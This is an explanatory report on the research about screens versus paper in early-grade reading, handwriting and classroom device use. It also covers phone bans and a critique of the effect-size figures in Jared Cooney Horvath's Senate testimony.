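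Dictionaries in digital books help children learn words. The effect on vocabulary was 0.49 in the four studies of digital books that had a dictionary and no other interactive features. The effect for digital books in general was 0.20. After an adjustment for small studies that may have gone unpublished, it fell to 0.09, which could be due to chance. A teacher might reasonably choose a digital book to introduce new words and a paper one for story time.

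The figure of −0.28 matters most for a rule about schools. In Education Week's *Reading on Screen vs. Print* (2021), Adriana Bus, one of the three researchers, describes videotaped lessons in which small groups of children competed to touch the digital book and were too busy looking for their chance to concentrate on the story. She advised organizing the session so that every child is sure of a turn. The school studies may also have differed from the others in their books or their children, because the setting was not randomly assigned. Family income may matter too. The effect was −0.19 in studies that included children from poor families and 0.05 in those with mainly middle- or high-income families.

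Some of these figures may be too large. In many of the studies, the tester knew which version each child had used, which can bias the scores. The tests also covered the particular story in the book. In the trials of apps, effects were larger on tests close to what children had practiced than on standardized ones, and the same may be true here. Tests of single stories also can't show whether small losses add up over a year, so an effect of −0.22 on understanding one story doesn't mean that a year of digital picture books would leave a child 0.22 standard deviations behind in reading.

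### A child alone with a tablet, or an adult with a book

Most prekindergartners cannot read a story by themselves, so a person or a recording has to read it to them. In seven of the studies, children had an adult's help with the paper book but used an enhanced digital book without help. They understood more with the adult and the paper book, again by 0.22 standard deviations.

This comparison changes both the medium and the adult's involvement, so it cannot show which mattered. It is also a weak test of digital books, because four of the seven included a dictionary. When children had the same amount of adult help with both versions, or none with either, digital books with features that supported the story did better than paper (0.20, in five studies), but plain digital books still did worse (−0.22, in ten studies).

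An earlier meta-analysis, by Takacs and colleagues in 2014, was more favorable to digital stories. Children who used a multimedia story understood it about as well as children who read a paper book with an adult's guidance, and better than children who had a paper book without that guidance. Adult guidance thus seems to matter a great deal, perhaps more than whether the story is on paper.

That supports the union's complaint about children alone with devices. A kindergarten teacher who hands out tablets at story time instead of reading aloud gives up something valuable, even if the digital stories are well made. But a teacher working with four children cannot read to the other sixteen. For them, the alternative to a good digital story may be a paper book they cannot read yet.

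Reading a tablet with an adult does not necessarily give a child the advantages of both. A 2012 study by Chiong and colleagues found that enhanced digital books led three- to six-year-olds and their parents to talk more about the device and push hands away more often than paper or plain digital books did. Richter and Courage found in 2017 that three- and four-year-olds looked away from a paper book more often than from a digital one. Children may watch a screen more closely and still follow less of the story if the device itself holds their attention.

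### Children who read for themselves

Recent experiments with first graders, who have begun to read on their own, have not found the screen disadvantage that is common among adults. In *Precursors of reading text comprehension from paper and screen in first graders* (Florit, De Carli and colleagues, 2023), 63 children read stories and informational texts both on paper and on a computer screen, and showed no overall difference in comprehension. *Reading from paper, computers, and tablets in the first grade* (Florit, De Carli and colleagues, 2025) added tablets and again found no general disadvantage for either kind of screen, and children grasped the main point of descriptive texts better on tablets. *Third graders' digital and paper text comprehension* (Ruffini, Pecini and colleagues, 2025) studied children just above the AFT's age span and found no effect of the medium for either good or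 poor readers.

These results are evidence against a large advantage for paper in first grade, but they don't rule out a small one. A study of 63 children could easily miss an effect of −0.1, which is about what the meta-analysis of tablets and e-readers found. *Reading comprehension on paper and screen in beginning readers* (Florit, 2025), an overview of three first-grade studies, also limits the conclusion to beginners with good reading skills and to shallower levels of comprehension. Struggling readers, whom teachers worry about most, might do worse on screens.

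The newest experiment tested older children and found an advantage for paper. In *Effects of Medium, Text Structure and Participant Characteristics on Reading Comprehension*, Tüchler and Cain (2026) randomly assigned 120 German students aged 9 to 12 to read two informational texts on paper or on a computer. The computer group answered about 0.6 fewer questions correctly, on a test with six questions about each text. Most of the gap came from boys, who answered 58 percent correctly on the computer and 69 percent on paper, compared with 68 and 69 percent for girls. The researchers did not test whether this difference between boys and girls could be due to chance. The digital texts filled two screens, so students had to scroll with a mouse, and Tüchler and Cain say a tablet might have produced different results. They also call earlier research on readers of this age sparse and inconclusive.

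The study of 63 first graders is also relevant to the AFT's demand for an end to online tests. Children's basic digital skills predicted how well they understood texts on the computer but not on paper. A reading test on a computer may therefore partly measure a six-year-old's computer skills. Such a mode effect, a change in scores caused by the medium of the test, could put children who have no computer at home at a disadvantage. This risk is a good reason to test beginning readers on paper, even in schools that use tablets for other things.

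### Learning letters by hand

The research on handwriting is more specific to young children. In 2005 Longcamp and colleagues taught 12 capital letters to children aged three to five over three weeks. Half copied the letters by hand and half typed them. The children who copied by hand were better at picking out the right letter from four shapes.

There are two main explanations for such results. The graphomotor hypothesis is that writing a letter helps a child remember it because the hand follows the letter's shape, whereas pressing A on a keyboard feels much the same as pressing M. The other explanation is that a five-year-old's handwritten letters come out differently every time, and seeing this variety teaches the child what makes an A an A. Li and James found support for the second explanation in 2016, when they taught five-year-olds four Greek symbols. Children who saw varied forms made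 fewer errors afterwards, even if they had only looked at them. If variety is the main benefit of handwriting, a screen that shows letters in several fonts could provide some of it.

In *The impact of handwriting and typing practice*, Ibaibarriaga, Acha and Perea (2025) tried to separate the two explanations. They recruited 50 children, averaging 5.4 years old, from the last year of kindergarten at a school in the Spanish Basque Country. The children knew most Spanish letters but did not yet read. So that no child had a head start, the researchers chose nine letters from the Georgian and Armenian alphabets and gave each a Spanish sound.

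They then assigned the children to four groups at random. Thirteen children copied the letters by hand and 13 traced them over dotted outlines. The other 24 typed them on a special keyboard, half seeing a single font on the screen and half seeing two. For each letter, the child looked at it, heard its sound, repeated the sound and reproduced the letter. Every child did this 12 times per letter, or 108 times in one session. The next day, the children practiced 16 invented words made from the same letters, such as "tofe" and "leso", six times each. Tests followed at the end of each session:

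| Test | Correct, handwriting groups | Correct, typing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the letters | 92% | 76% |
| Writing the letters after hearing their sounds | 65% | 28% |
| Picking out the trained letter from four shapes | about 92% | about 92% |
| Reading the invented words aloud | 72% | 38% |
| Writing the invented words after hearing them | 69% | 8% |
| Picking out the trained word from two | 62% | 48% |

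The largest gap was in writing the words, but it is the least informative because all the children took the writing tests by hand, and the typing groups had never practiced forming these letters. Reading the words aloud is a fairer test, and the handwriting groups still got almost twice as many right. In the last test, the typing groups did no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the handwriting groups were not far above it. The handwriting advantage Longcamp found in recognizing single letters did not reappear, perhaps because the test was so easy that nearly everyone did well.

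Copying and tracing both worked better than typing, and the second font made no clear difference to the children who typed. This favors the graphomotor hypothesis, although the children who copied freehand named more letters correctly than those who traced (99 versus 85 percent). But five-year-olds unused to a keyboard have to hunt for each key, which may have drawn their attention away from the letter. The groups were also small, and the tests came right after the practice. Ibaibarriaga and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that others should test how much children retain long term.

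Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether the benefit extends from letters to words. In 2015 Kiefer and colleagues trained German five-year-olds on real letters for four weeks, and those who had written by hand were better at reading and writing words. In 2020 Mayer and colleagues trained children aged four to six for seven weeks with a pencil, a stylus on a tablet, or a keyboard. The pencil group recognized letters better, but was no better than the keyboard group at reading or writing words. Ibaibarriaga and colleagues attribute this to a test that was too hard and had only four words. That is plausible, but the longest of these training studies still did not find the benefit that matters most for reading.

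The evidence for handwriting over typing is weaker for second graders. In 2014 Ouellette and Tims found that they recognized and spelled invented words equally well whether they had practiced by hand or by typing. How much they learned depended heavily on how well they could already type. Handwriting may matter most while children are learning their letters, a stage most finish well before the end of second grade.

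All these experiments compared handwriting with typing, but a ban on screens covers much more than typing. Young children mostly tap and swipe on tablets, and they can also write on them with a stylus. The results are a good argument against replacing handwriting practice with keyboard practice in kindergarten. They do not show that twenty minutes with a phonics app in the afternoon weakens a child's memory of letters written in pencil that morning.

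### Taking notes

Weingarten's other claim, about taking notes on paper, has little to do with the early grades. Taking notes requires a student to listen, decide what matters and write it down while the speaker keeps talking. A first grader who needs half a minute to write "because" cannot do this with either a pencil or a keyboard.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2014, Pam Mueller and Daniel Oppenheimer had university students take notes on recorded talks. Those with laptops copied more of the speaker's exact words and did worse on questions about concepts than those who wrote by hand. In 2021 Heather Urry and colleagues repeated the experiment, also with university students. The laptop users again copied more, but they did about as well on the test as those who wrote by hand.

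Pooled results still lean toward handwriting. Horvath's *Written Testimony* to the US Senate puts the average effect of typing notes at −0.21, and at −0.58 in classes of more than 30 minutes. Chalkbeat's *A viral case against screens in schools is winning converts* says that Horvath is perhaps on the strongest ground with the research on reading and note-taking, but that researchers debate it. Even if Horvath's figures are right, they give high schools and universities a reason to reconsider laptops in lectures but don't show whether a five-year-old should use a tablet.

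### Paper first, or no screens

These experiments support reading stories aloud from paper books, teaching letters with a pencil and testing reading on paper in kindergarten. The advantage of a paper story over a plain digital one is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and somewhat more in school groups. That is enough to make paper the normal choice, especially since schools already know how to use it. The advantage of handwriting over typing can be much larger, but researchers have measured it mainly on letters and words that children had just practiced.

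These experiments give less support for eliminating screens entirely. Children understood some digital stories better than the paper versions, and first graders read about equally well on paper and on screens. None of these researchers compared a class that used screens for a few minutes a day with a class that never did. For reading and writing, the evidence supports using paper first and screens for limited purposes, such as playing a narrated story when no adult is free to help.

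The best argument for a ban is that schools may choose poor digital books. In 28 of the 39 picture-book studies, children used commercially published digital books, and with a few exceptions these lacked the storytelling techniques that adults use to keep a child's attention on the plot. If teachers cannot tell the good books from the rest, a ban would protect children from many poor ones but also remove a few useful ones. A short list of approved titles would protect children about as well and keep the useful books, provided that someone other than the publishers drew it up.

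## 2020 to 2025: a device for every five-year-old, then second thoughts

When schools closed in March 2020, kindergartners could attend class only through a screen. Districts rushed to buy every student a laptop or tablet, partly with federal relief money, and many schools kept handing them out after the buildings reopened. One-to-one programs, which in Maine had begun with seventh graders, reached five-year-olds because of an emergency. No trial had shown that children that young needed their own device. In the app studies, they typically used one for about twenty minutes at a time, so a shared cart of tablets would have been enough.

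### How many young children have a school device

In a March 2021 Education Week survey, 42 percent of educators recalled that their schools had a device for every elementary student before the pandemic, and 84 percent said they had one for each by the time of the survey (*During COVID-19, Schools Have Made a Mad Dash to 1-to-1 Computing*, 2021). Bushweller (2022), in *What the Massive Shift to 1-to-1 Computing Means for Schools, in Charts*, gives almost the same figures but attributes them to district leaders only. The pre-pandemic figure relies on memory, but it is close to the 43 percent that the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), an association of school technology officials, gave as the 2020 figure for elementary schools, according to K-12 Dive.

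These figures cover all of elementary school, through fifth grade. For the early grades, the best source is CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey from the first weeks of that year. It found that 78 percent of districts had one-to-one programs from kindergarten through second grade, compared with 84 percent in grades 3 to 5 and 90 percent in middle school. Another 16 percent had no plans to give the youngest students their own devices. Heubeck's *Tech for Young Students* (2026) notes that the 78 percent includes districts that let children bring a device from home.

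The share for the early grades before the pandemic was probably below 43 percent, since the youngest students still lag behind the rest of elementary school, but there is no equally good figure for it. CoSN counted districts, not children, so a rural district with 400 students counts as much as Los Angeles. The 607 responses came from technology officials who chose to answer, and the survey's partners included companies that sell to schools.

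Teachers gave similar accounts in an informal New York Times survey, which ABS News Service's *350 Teachers Describe How Screens Are Taking Over Classrooms* (2025) reproduces. In the survey, 81 percent of elementary teachers said students at their school received devices for class by kindergarten, though that could mean a shared set. Nearly all of the 20 largest districts told the newspaper they provided devices from kindergarten or earlier.

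Prekindergarten is the least documented part of the age range the AFT's call covers. *Screens in Schools* (Aniefuna, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the research organization RAND in which about two-thirds of prekindergarten teachers reported using electronic games. That figure would not distinguish classes that share one tablet from classes that have twenty.

### How long they use it

Cambridge, Massachusetts, issues Chromebooks to students in every grade and collected usage data over 23 days in April and May 2026. Cambridge Day (2026) reported median daily use of about 17 minutes in kindergarten and 25 minutes in first and second grade, compared with an estimated 71 minutes of class use in high school. The data exclude smartboards and other shared screens, which "no screens" would cover if read literally. They also come from a single district, and the medians don't show how much time the heaviest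 users spent.

Over a five-day week, those medians add up to roughly 85 minutes in kindergarten and two hours in each of the next two grades. The typical program in Kim and Gilbert's collection of app studies took a little under an hour a week. Children in Cambridge spend more time on devices than the typical study tested, but they still spend most of the school day without them.

Other measurements come from companies that sell software to schools and have an interest in low numbers. Lightspeed Systems, whose product monitors student devices, says elementary students average under 40 minutes a day in school. Lightspeed counts an app only while it is the active window on an unlocked device. The company has also published an average of 77 minutes on district devices for all grades. ClassLink's *A Snapshot of Screen Time for 5.5 Million Students* puts the total at 41 minutes, even including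 use at home. The gap between 77 and 41 shows how much the result depends on which districts and activity a company counts.

| Students | Time on devices or programs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten, Cambridge | 17 minutes a day (median) | District usage data |
| Grades 1 and 2, Cambridge | 25 minutes a day (median) | District usage data |
| Elementary school, US | Under 40 minutes a day in school (average) | Vendor's activity data |
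| Elementary school, US | An hour or less a day, according to most teachers | Teachers' estimates |
| Preschool, Miami-Dade | 15 minutes a week, on one program | District report |

The Miami-Dade figure, from WLRN (2026), covers a single literacy and numeracy program, so it is a minimum for that district. Nobody seems to have measured device use from prekindergarten through second grade in a nationally representative sample. Without such data, twenty minutes to an hour a day is only a reasonable guess for most children from kindergarten up.

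It is harder to establish what children do in those minutes. Cambridge classified 98 to 99 percent of Chromebook use through fifth grade as instructional, but an activity counted as instruction can be mostly a game. Heubeck describes a kindergartner in Fairbanks, Alaska, who talked obsessively at home about the coins he had collected on his school iPad and had avoided moving up a level so he could play more. When his mother, Alice Rhee, volunteered at the school, she saw teachers bring out the devices after recess or lunch, when children were restless.

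A 2024 study that Heubeck cites supports part of her account. Fourteen teachers from six schools in a large urban district told researchers that tablets freed them to work with small groups or test children individually. Some also said that children quickly learned to get around restrictions, and one kindergarten teacher said they had "all learned how to get onto YouTube." The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are. But even if the software taught nothing, a teacher might keep the tablets to occupy the rest of the class while working with a few children.

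Schools also kept devices because of testing. Teachers told the Times that even students who cannot yet read or type need practice with devices because most standardized tests are now online. The AFT's inclusion of online tests in its demand matters because schools will keep preparing children on screens if the tests stay there.

### Books return in Sweden

Some districts changed their minds about devices for young children before the best-known critics took up the subject. In 2022, Santa Barbara, California, stopped providing a device for every kindergartner, and Springfield, Missouri, cut back on technology for its youngest students, according to The Hechinger Report. Wichita, Kansas, removed screen time from prekindergarten and kindergarten in 2024.

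In July 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, backed such doubts in its report *Technology in education: A tool on whose terms?* The report concluded that good, impartial evidence of the benefits was scarce, and urged governments to adopt technology only where it supports learning. It cited a survey in 17 US states in which only 11 percent of teachers and administrators had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. UNESCO objected to the purchase of untested products, which a district could address by buying only programs that had done well in trials. It did not propose removing screens from the early grades.

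Sweden went further. Its preschool curriculum had required digital tools since 2019. In 2023 Lotta Edholm, then the schools minister, announced that the government would drop this requirement, which it did in 2025. The government also funded printed textbooks, with 685 million kronor in the first year, and called for more reading on paper and more handwriting, especially for younger children. Older students continued to use computers for many purposes.

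The government drew partly on a statement from the Karolinska Institute, a medical university near Stockholm, which said there was "clear scientific evidence" that digital tools impair learning. The statement was an expert comment on a proposed national strategy and reported no new experiment. Its claim overstates the research on young children, given the gains in the app trials.

Swedish politicians also pointed to fourth graders' reading scores, which fell from 555 to 544 on an international test between 2016 and 2021. As with the American scores, this is only a correlation, and results over a longer period are mixed. Swedish fifteen-year-olds' average reading score on PISA, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's international test, rose from 483 in 2012 to 506 in 2018, while schools were buying devices, then fell to 487 in 2022.

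No one has yet measured the effect of Sweden's reversal on young children. A child who was three in 2023 was only six in 2026, and the main international tests start in fourth grade. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) reported on PISA results released in September 2026, but the students tested had left preschool about ten years earlier. Sweden shows that a national government can change course, but it will take years to find out whether its children read better as a result. Comparison will be difficult because the change applied to the whole country at once.

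### Haidt's argument, from phones to tablets

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, did more than anyone to bring the subject to a wide public. His 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* argued that smartphones and social media had replaced time with friends and made teenagers anxious and depressed, but it treated school tablets as a side issue at most. He extended the case to classrooms in an April 2026 talk, which he published with a transcript in *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*. He said in the talk that he now thinks the damage to attention is even greater than the damage to mental health.

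Haidt objected to one-to-one programs because a laptop or tablet is also an entertainment system. He argued that a child with internet access will find games and videos that compete with the lesson. He added that test scores fell after the devices arrived, but conceded that he "can't prove" the devices were responsible. He also said Sweden had changed course after years of declining scores, but omitted the rise before 2018. He asked how eight-year-olds could be expected to learn with a computer in front of them when college students struggle to.

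An eight-year-old may have less self-control than a college student, but college students control their own laptops, while first-grade teachers control the tablets. Haidt's claim about brain development concerns puberty, so it does not connect the two cases either. Of his arguments, the one about competing entertainment applies best to six-year-olds, as the reports of YouTube in kindergarten show, but it would justify a locked device with three approved apps as readily as no device.

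Haidt also wants companies to prove their products safe before children use them, and Weingarten seems to put the burden of proof on companies too. Anyone who shares that view can support the AFT's demand without believing that tablets have already done harm.

### What phone bans achieved

Phone bans were the first large victory for Haidt's side. By May 2026, Sparks reported, at least 38 states had restricted or banned phones in school. Weingarten told her audience that teachers in those states found students noticeably more engaged. The union now wanted to limit other screens too. By then, researchers had begun to measure the bans' effects.

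In May 2023, Florida adopted the first statewide school phone ban, which applied only during lessons. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) compared schools where students had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose at first and then subsided, and test scores improved in the second year. AEI, a think tank, gives the average gain as 1.1 percentile points, while The Hechinger Report, working from a draft, put it at less than one. For a student in the middle of the distribution, 1.1 points is an effect size of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is small even by Kraft's standards.

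AEI reasonably considers the estimate conservative, because the ban may also have helped the comparison schools, which had little phone use. It also notes that overall scores were 2 to 3 percentile points higher than before the ban, but that rise would include the effects of everything else that changed in Florida in those two years.

The national evidence is less favorable. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared about 4,600 schools that make students lock their phones in pouches with other schools across the country. The share of students using phones in class for non-academic purposes fell from 61 to 13 percent, according to Whiteboard Advisors, a consultancy. Yet average effects on test scores were close to zero, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. Students' well-being fell in the first year and improved later.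 The researchers found little effect on attendance or on how attentive students said they were in class, although Whiteboard Advisors reports that teachers saw less distraction.

These results give reason to doubt that scores will jump once a distraction is removed. They provide little evidence about school tablets for six-year-olds, though, because a teenager's phone is the student's own and competes with the lesson. Education Week (2026) reported on a study that tracked teenagers' phones and found 70 minutes of use during the school day. Most of it went to social media, YouTube and games, and educational apps were among the least used. A first grader's tablet belongs to the school and is usually used for part of the lesson or as a substitute for one. Removing it therefore does more than return time to the teacher's plan, as removing a phone does. Part of the plan has to be replaced, and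 the result depends on the replacement.

The Florida gains may also have a cause that doesn't apply to first graders. Figlio and Özek found fewer unexcused absences after the ban, which could explain a large part of the improvement, but six-year-olds seldom decide for themselves whether to go to school. The effects were also stronger in middle and high schools, where more students own smartphones. The experience with phones does suggest that evaluations of screen bans in the early grades should follow schools for several years, since the first year of a ban can look worse than later ones.

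### Less able to pay attention, or less willing

In her fall essay, Weingarten also cited a 2025 survey in which 88 percent of 3,000 teachers said their students' attention spans were getting shorter. She noted the psychologist Daniel Willingham's view that students are probably less willing to pay attention rather than less able.

Willingham reviewed the research in *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column in the AFT's magazine, American Educator. If screens had damaged children's ability to concentrate, their scores on standard tests of attention should have fallen over the decades. In one test, people cross out every letter d with two dashes on a page of very similar figures. A review of 179 reports published between 1990 and 2021 found no change in children's average performance and a slight improvement in adults'. Another review covered more than 135,000 people who repeated sequences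 of digits or locations in reverse order. It found small declines, with effect sizes of −0.06 for digits and −0.17 for locations. Willingham concluded that any loss of ability is too small to account for what teachers describe.

He therefore proposed two other explanations. Digital entertainment may teach children to expect immediate rewards, which makes distant ones like good grades less attractive. Studies have found a modest link between technology use and this kind of impatience, with an effect size of about 0.25. Or children may find schoolwork more boring because they unconsciously compare it with whatever else they could be doing. In one experiment, people sat alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes. Those in a room with a laptop, puzzles and crayons they were not allowed to touch reported more boredom than those in a bare room.

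Willingham was more careful than Weingarten's summary implies. He wrote that there was too little research to establish that either explanation plays a substantial role. His examples are mostly about phones, which few six-year-olds carry. The boredom theory could still apply to a first-grade classroom, where having a tablet full of games on the shelf might make handwriting seem duller. Nobody has tested this with young children, but if it is true, schools should remove the games or keep the tablets out of sight.

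Willingham also suggested that phone bans could test the theory. If students learn that the phone is never available at school, they should stop comparing lessons with it and be less bored. The pouch study, a rough first test, found little change in self-reported attention, which does not support the theory. However, students in those schools may still have had laptops on their desks, so they may still have had an entertaining alternative to the lesson.

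The 88 percent comes from *Preparing learners to thrive in a changing world*, published by Cambridge International, which runs school examinations around the world. Cambridge asked teachers how they thought students' attention span was changing, and they could answer that it was getting shorter, getting longer or not changing, or that they were unsure or didn't know. The question didn't specify a starting date or an age group, or define attention span. A physics teacher comparing today's sixteen-year-olds with those of 2010 and a second-grade teacher comparing this class with last year's would both count toward the total.

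A majority this large is good evidence that teachers in many countries find it harder to hold students' attention. It cannot show how much attention has changed, because nobody measured it and teachers may remember earlier classes as better than they were. It also cannot show the cause. When the same teachers chose the greatest challenge that technology poses for students' future, 34 percent picked over-reliance on it and 18 percent picked distraction and reduced attention.

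Surveys closer to the AFT's age span have produced similar answers. AccuTrain's *How to Address Students' Shortening Attention Spans*, which summarizes a Hechinger Report story, cites a study in which 75 percent of teachers from kindergarten through second grade said attention spans had dropped since the pandemic. In an Education Week survey from January 2026, 72 percent of early educators said their students had more trouble following instructions than children of the same age two years earlier. Many of these children were new to school, so kindergarten tablets can hardly have caused the trouble they had in their first months there. Home life and the years before school are more likely causes.

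### Pediatric advice and screens at home

In 2016 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised families to limit children aged two to five to an hour a day of high-quality programs. It has no set time limit for screens in schools, according to The Hechinger Report, and recommends active uses such as coding or making a video over watching for entertainment. That distinction is hard to apply to a five-year-old practicing letter sounds on a screen, because the child is neither coding nor being entertained.

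The academy issued a new policy statement on children and digital media in 2026. Its lead author, Tiffany Munzer of the University of Michigan, told Heubeck that excessive device use can crowd out human connection in the classroom, and that a teacher who knows a child can tie a lesson to the child's life. Munzer also warned that children with ADHD or autism may be more likely to stray from the assigned program, which is a reason to choose software with particular care for the children with disabilities whom the AFT would exempt from its ban. She judges a classroom device by the purpose it would serve, which allows for some screen use in the early grades.

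Much of the worry about young children and screens rests on studies of home use. Willingham reports that across dozens of studies, children with more screen time had slightly weaker control of their attention. In most studies that followed the same children over time, screen time predicted later attention problems, even after researchers accounted for earlier ones, but the link was small. Some of these studies found no harm when parents chose educational programs and watched with their children. Parents with the time to do that probably differ in other ways too, so the programs may not explain the result.

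School results show a similar pattern. In *Screen Time and Standardized Academic Achievement Tests in Elementary School* (2025), Li and colleagues compared parents' reports of their young children's screen time with the children's later scores on Ontario's provincial tests. Among more than 3,000 third graders, each additional hour a day was associated with roughly 10 percent lower odds of reaching a higher level in reading or math. If 60 percent of children would otherwise reach a given level, that reduction would bring the share down to about 57 percent. The researchers adjusted for family income and similar differences, but they could not account for every reason some households use screens more than others.

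None of this measures classroom use. Screens at home often replace sleep, play or talk with a parent, whereas a school tablet replaces another part of the school day. School use still adds to a child's total screen time, and parents like Rhee, who had kept screen activities out of the home, cannot prevent that. But the typical first grader in Cambridge uses a Chromebook for 25 minutes a day, and only on school days. Even if those minutes did as much harm as the same time at home, the expected loss would be less than half the three percentage points in the Ontario example.

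## January 2026: Jared Cooney Horvath's case to the US Senate

In her speech, Weingarten relied more on Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who runs an education consulting company, than on any other researcher. On 15 January 2026, four months before the speech, he told the US Senate's commerce committee, "When tech enters education, learning goes down." According to Chalkbeat, the testimony has been viewed well over 2 million times on C-SPAN's YouTube page, and at least one parent has taken copies of his book to school board meetings.

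Horvath taught school in the early 2000s, earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Melbourne and has worked at Harvard, according to *What If Ed Tech Does More Harm Than Good?*, Hess's (2026) interview with him. He first made his case to a wide audience in a November 2024 essay for Haidt's newsletter, then expanded it in a self-published 2025 book, *The Digital Delusion*. TeachersFirst's *What a Viral EdTech Argument Teaches Us About Media Literacy and Influence* (2026), a post on a website for teachers, points out that he has no peer-reviewed research on educational technology. He could still be right, but independent experts do not seem to have checked his calculations before senators heard them.

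Two days before the hearing, the AFT and 16 other education and library organizations wrote to the committee to defend supervised technology in schools. They asked senators to distinguish it from unsupervised entertainment at home, TeachersFirst reports. Horvath testified that using technology in school also harms learning, and by May the union's president was citing him.

In his written testimony, Horvath argued that students who use computers more at school do worse on international tests, that pooled studies show most educational technology falls short of ordinary teaching, and that screens interfere with learning by encouraging students to switch between tasks. Instead of a ban, he recommended independent trials of products before the federal government pays for them, checks on whether online tests give the same results as paper ones, and age-appropriate limits in federally supported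 early education.

### An effect-size table with 0.42 taken off

Horvath drew on 398 meta-analyses covering 21,155 studies and gave senators an overall effect size of −0.13. The studies themselves had averaged +0.29. He had subtracted 0.42 from every result, because he took that to be the average impact of ordinary classroom instruction. A note under the table discloses this, but a reader who sees only the minus signs will conclude that students learned less with technology than without it. Adding 0.42 back restores the original averages:

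| Category | Studies | As shown to the Senate | With 0.42 added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All educational technology | 21,155 | −0.13 | +0.29 |
| Primary years | 781 | −0.03 | +0.39 |
| Secondary years | 745 | −0.11 | +0.31 |
| Literacy | 1,109 | −0.09 | +0.33 |
| One-to-one laptops | 162 | −0.30 | +0.12 |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | 283 | +0.10 | +0.52 |
| Learning disorders | 245 | +0.05 | +0.47 |

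Primary school is the closest match to the ages covered by the AFT's call, although it usually lasts until children are eleven or twelve. The restored average is higher for primary school than for secondary school. Even after the subtraction, the primary shortfall of 0.03 is smaller than its standard error of 0.04, so chance could easily explain it. The same is true of 6 of the 11 rows in the full table, including literacy, math and all technology combined. Even if 0.42 were the right benchmark, the figures would show a clear shortfall only for one-to-one laptops, online courses, secondary schools and disadvantaged students.

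Two rows stay positive after the subtraction, those for intelligent tutoring systems and learning disorders. Intelligent tutoring systems are programs that choose each question based on the student's earlier answers, and the learning disorders row covers similar practice for students who have them. Horvath told Hess that both appear to bring meaningful benefits because students repeat narrow skills with clear right and wrong answers. A first grader practicing letter sounds is doing the same kind of work. The AFT's exception would probably let a child with a learning disorder use such a program, but not a classmate without one.

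### What Hattie's average contains

Horvath has described his benchmark in more than one way. *The EdTech Revolution Has Failed*, his 2024 essay, presents 0.42 as the average number of standard deviations a typical student must improve each year from kindergarten through twelfth grade to stay in the middle of the national ranking. It also gives a second estimate, 0.40, from the education researcher John Hattie. In his testimony, Horvath cites only Hattie and describes 0.42 as the average impact of ordinary instruction.

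Hattie ranks influences on achievement by their average effect size. In *Visible Learning*, a review of the 2023 book that Horvath cites, Boulhrir (2025) reports that Hattie combined more than 2,100 meta-analyses and treats effects above 0.40 as meaningful. The 0.40 threshold is the average effect of everything he studied, according to Visible Learning's *Hattie Ranking*. Hattie called it the "hinge point" and judged influences by whether they fell above or below it.

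Much of what Hattie studied is not instruction. A 2019 version of his list from his publisher, Corwin, *Visible Learning 250+ Influences on Student Achievement*, includes family income and status (0.52), corporal punishment at home (−0.33), moving between schools (−0.30) and a parent's military deployment (−0.16). An average of all these does not measure how much children learn from a normal lesson. Horvath's use of 0.42 also conflicts with Hattie's own labels. Education Week quotes the researcher Robert Slavin as saying that Hattie's color-coded dials assign effects of 0.15 to 0.40 to what teachers achieve without any special program. On that scale, 0.42 is already better than ordinary teaching.

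The average also mixes before-and-after gains with comparisons between groups, as one reader objected in reply to Gelman (2018), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman. A before-and-after gain includes everything a child learned in the meantime, from any source, so it is usually much larger than a difference between groups. When researchers compare randomly assigned groups, the typical result is far below 0.40. *Hattie's Claims*, a critic's blog post, cites a 2019 analysis by Lortie-Forgues and Inglis that found an average of 0.06 in such trials. Under Horvath's method, the average education program in those trials, with or without a screen, would score −0.36.

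The 0.42 figure does not work as a measure of a year's growth either, because young children gain much more in a year, measured in standard deviations, than high school students do, and an average over thirteen grades suits neither. Corwin Connect, in his publisher's reply to Hattie's critics, concedes that the right average depends on age and on what the test measures. The trials of apps for young children typically lasted a few months, so comparing their effects with a full year of schooling makes little sense.

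Hattie has been inconsistent about the 0.4 figure. *A Year's Progress?*, another post by the same critic, quotes Hattie's commercial website in 2021 as equating 0.4 with a year's growth, but also quotes his 2012 book: "I did not say that we use this hinge point for making decisions". In the technology chapter of his 2023 book, Hattie concluded that technology had made a difference. Adam Sparks, who develops a writing tool for schools and so has an interest in the matter, quotes that conclusion in *Edtech is worth fighting for (2 of 2)*.

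### Counting the teacher twice

Suppose two second-grade classes both average 50 points on a reading test in September, with a standard deviation of 10. One class has its usual lessons and reaches 54.2 by June, a gain of 0.42 standard deviations. The other class has laptops and reaches 55.4. Researchers comparing the classes in June would find a 1.2-point difference and report an effect size of 0.12, the figure for one-to-one laptops in Horvath's data.

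That result already excludes the 4.2 points from ordinary teaching, because both classes gained them. Horvath subtracts them again and gets −0.30, as though the laptop class had finished three points behind instead of 1.2 points ahead.

His method would work for a study without a comparison class. If researchers had followed only the laptop class, they would have reported its whole gain of 5.4 points, or 0.54. Subtracting 0.42 would then leave a reasonable estimate of what the laptops added. Some of the 21,155 studies may have had no comparison group, but a single subtraction cannot be right for both those studies and the ones that compared two groups. It can also be hard to tell what the comparison group did. ASCD's *Interpreting education research and effect sizes*, an interview in which Hattie took part, includes the complaint that researchers often have a poor understanding of what "business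 as usual" was.

Horvath has a better argument that doesn't depend on subtraction. If nearly everything schools try has some positive effect, a positive effect is a weak reason to buy anything, and schools should spend their time and money on whatever works best. In *The Digital Delusion* he contrasts technology with explicit instruction (0.64), guided discussion (0.82) and jigsaw teaching (1.16), in which each student learns one part of a topic and teaches it to the others. He is right in principle that schools should compare technology with other uses of the same time.

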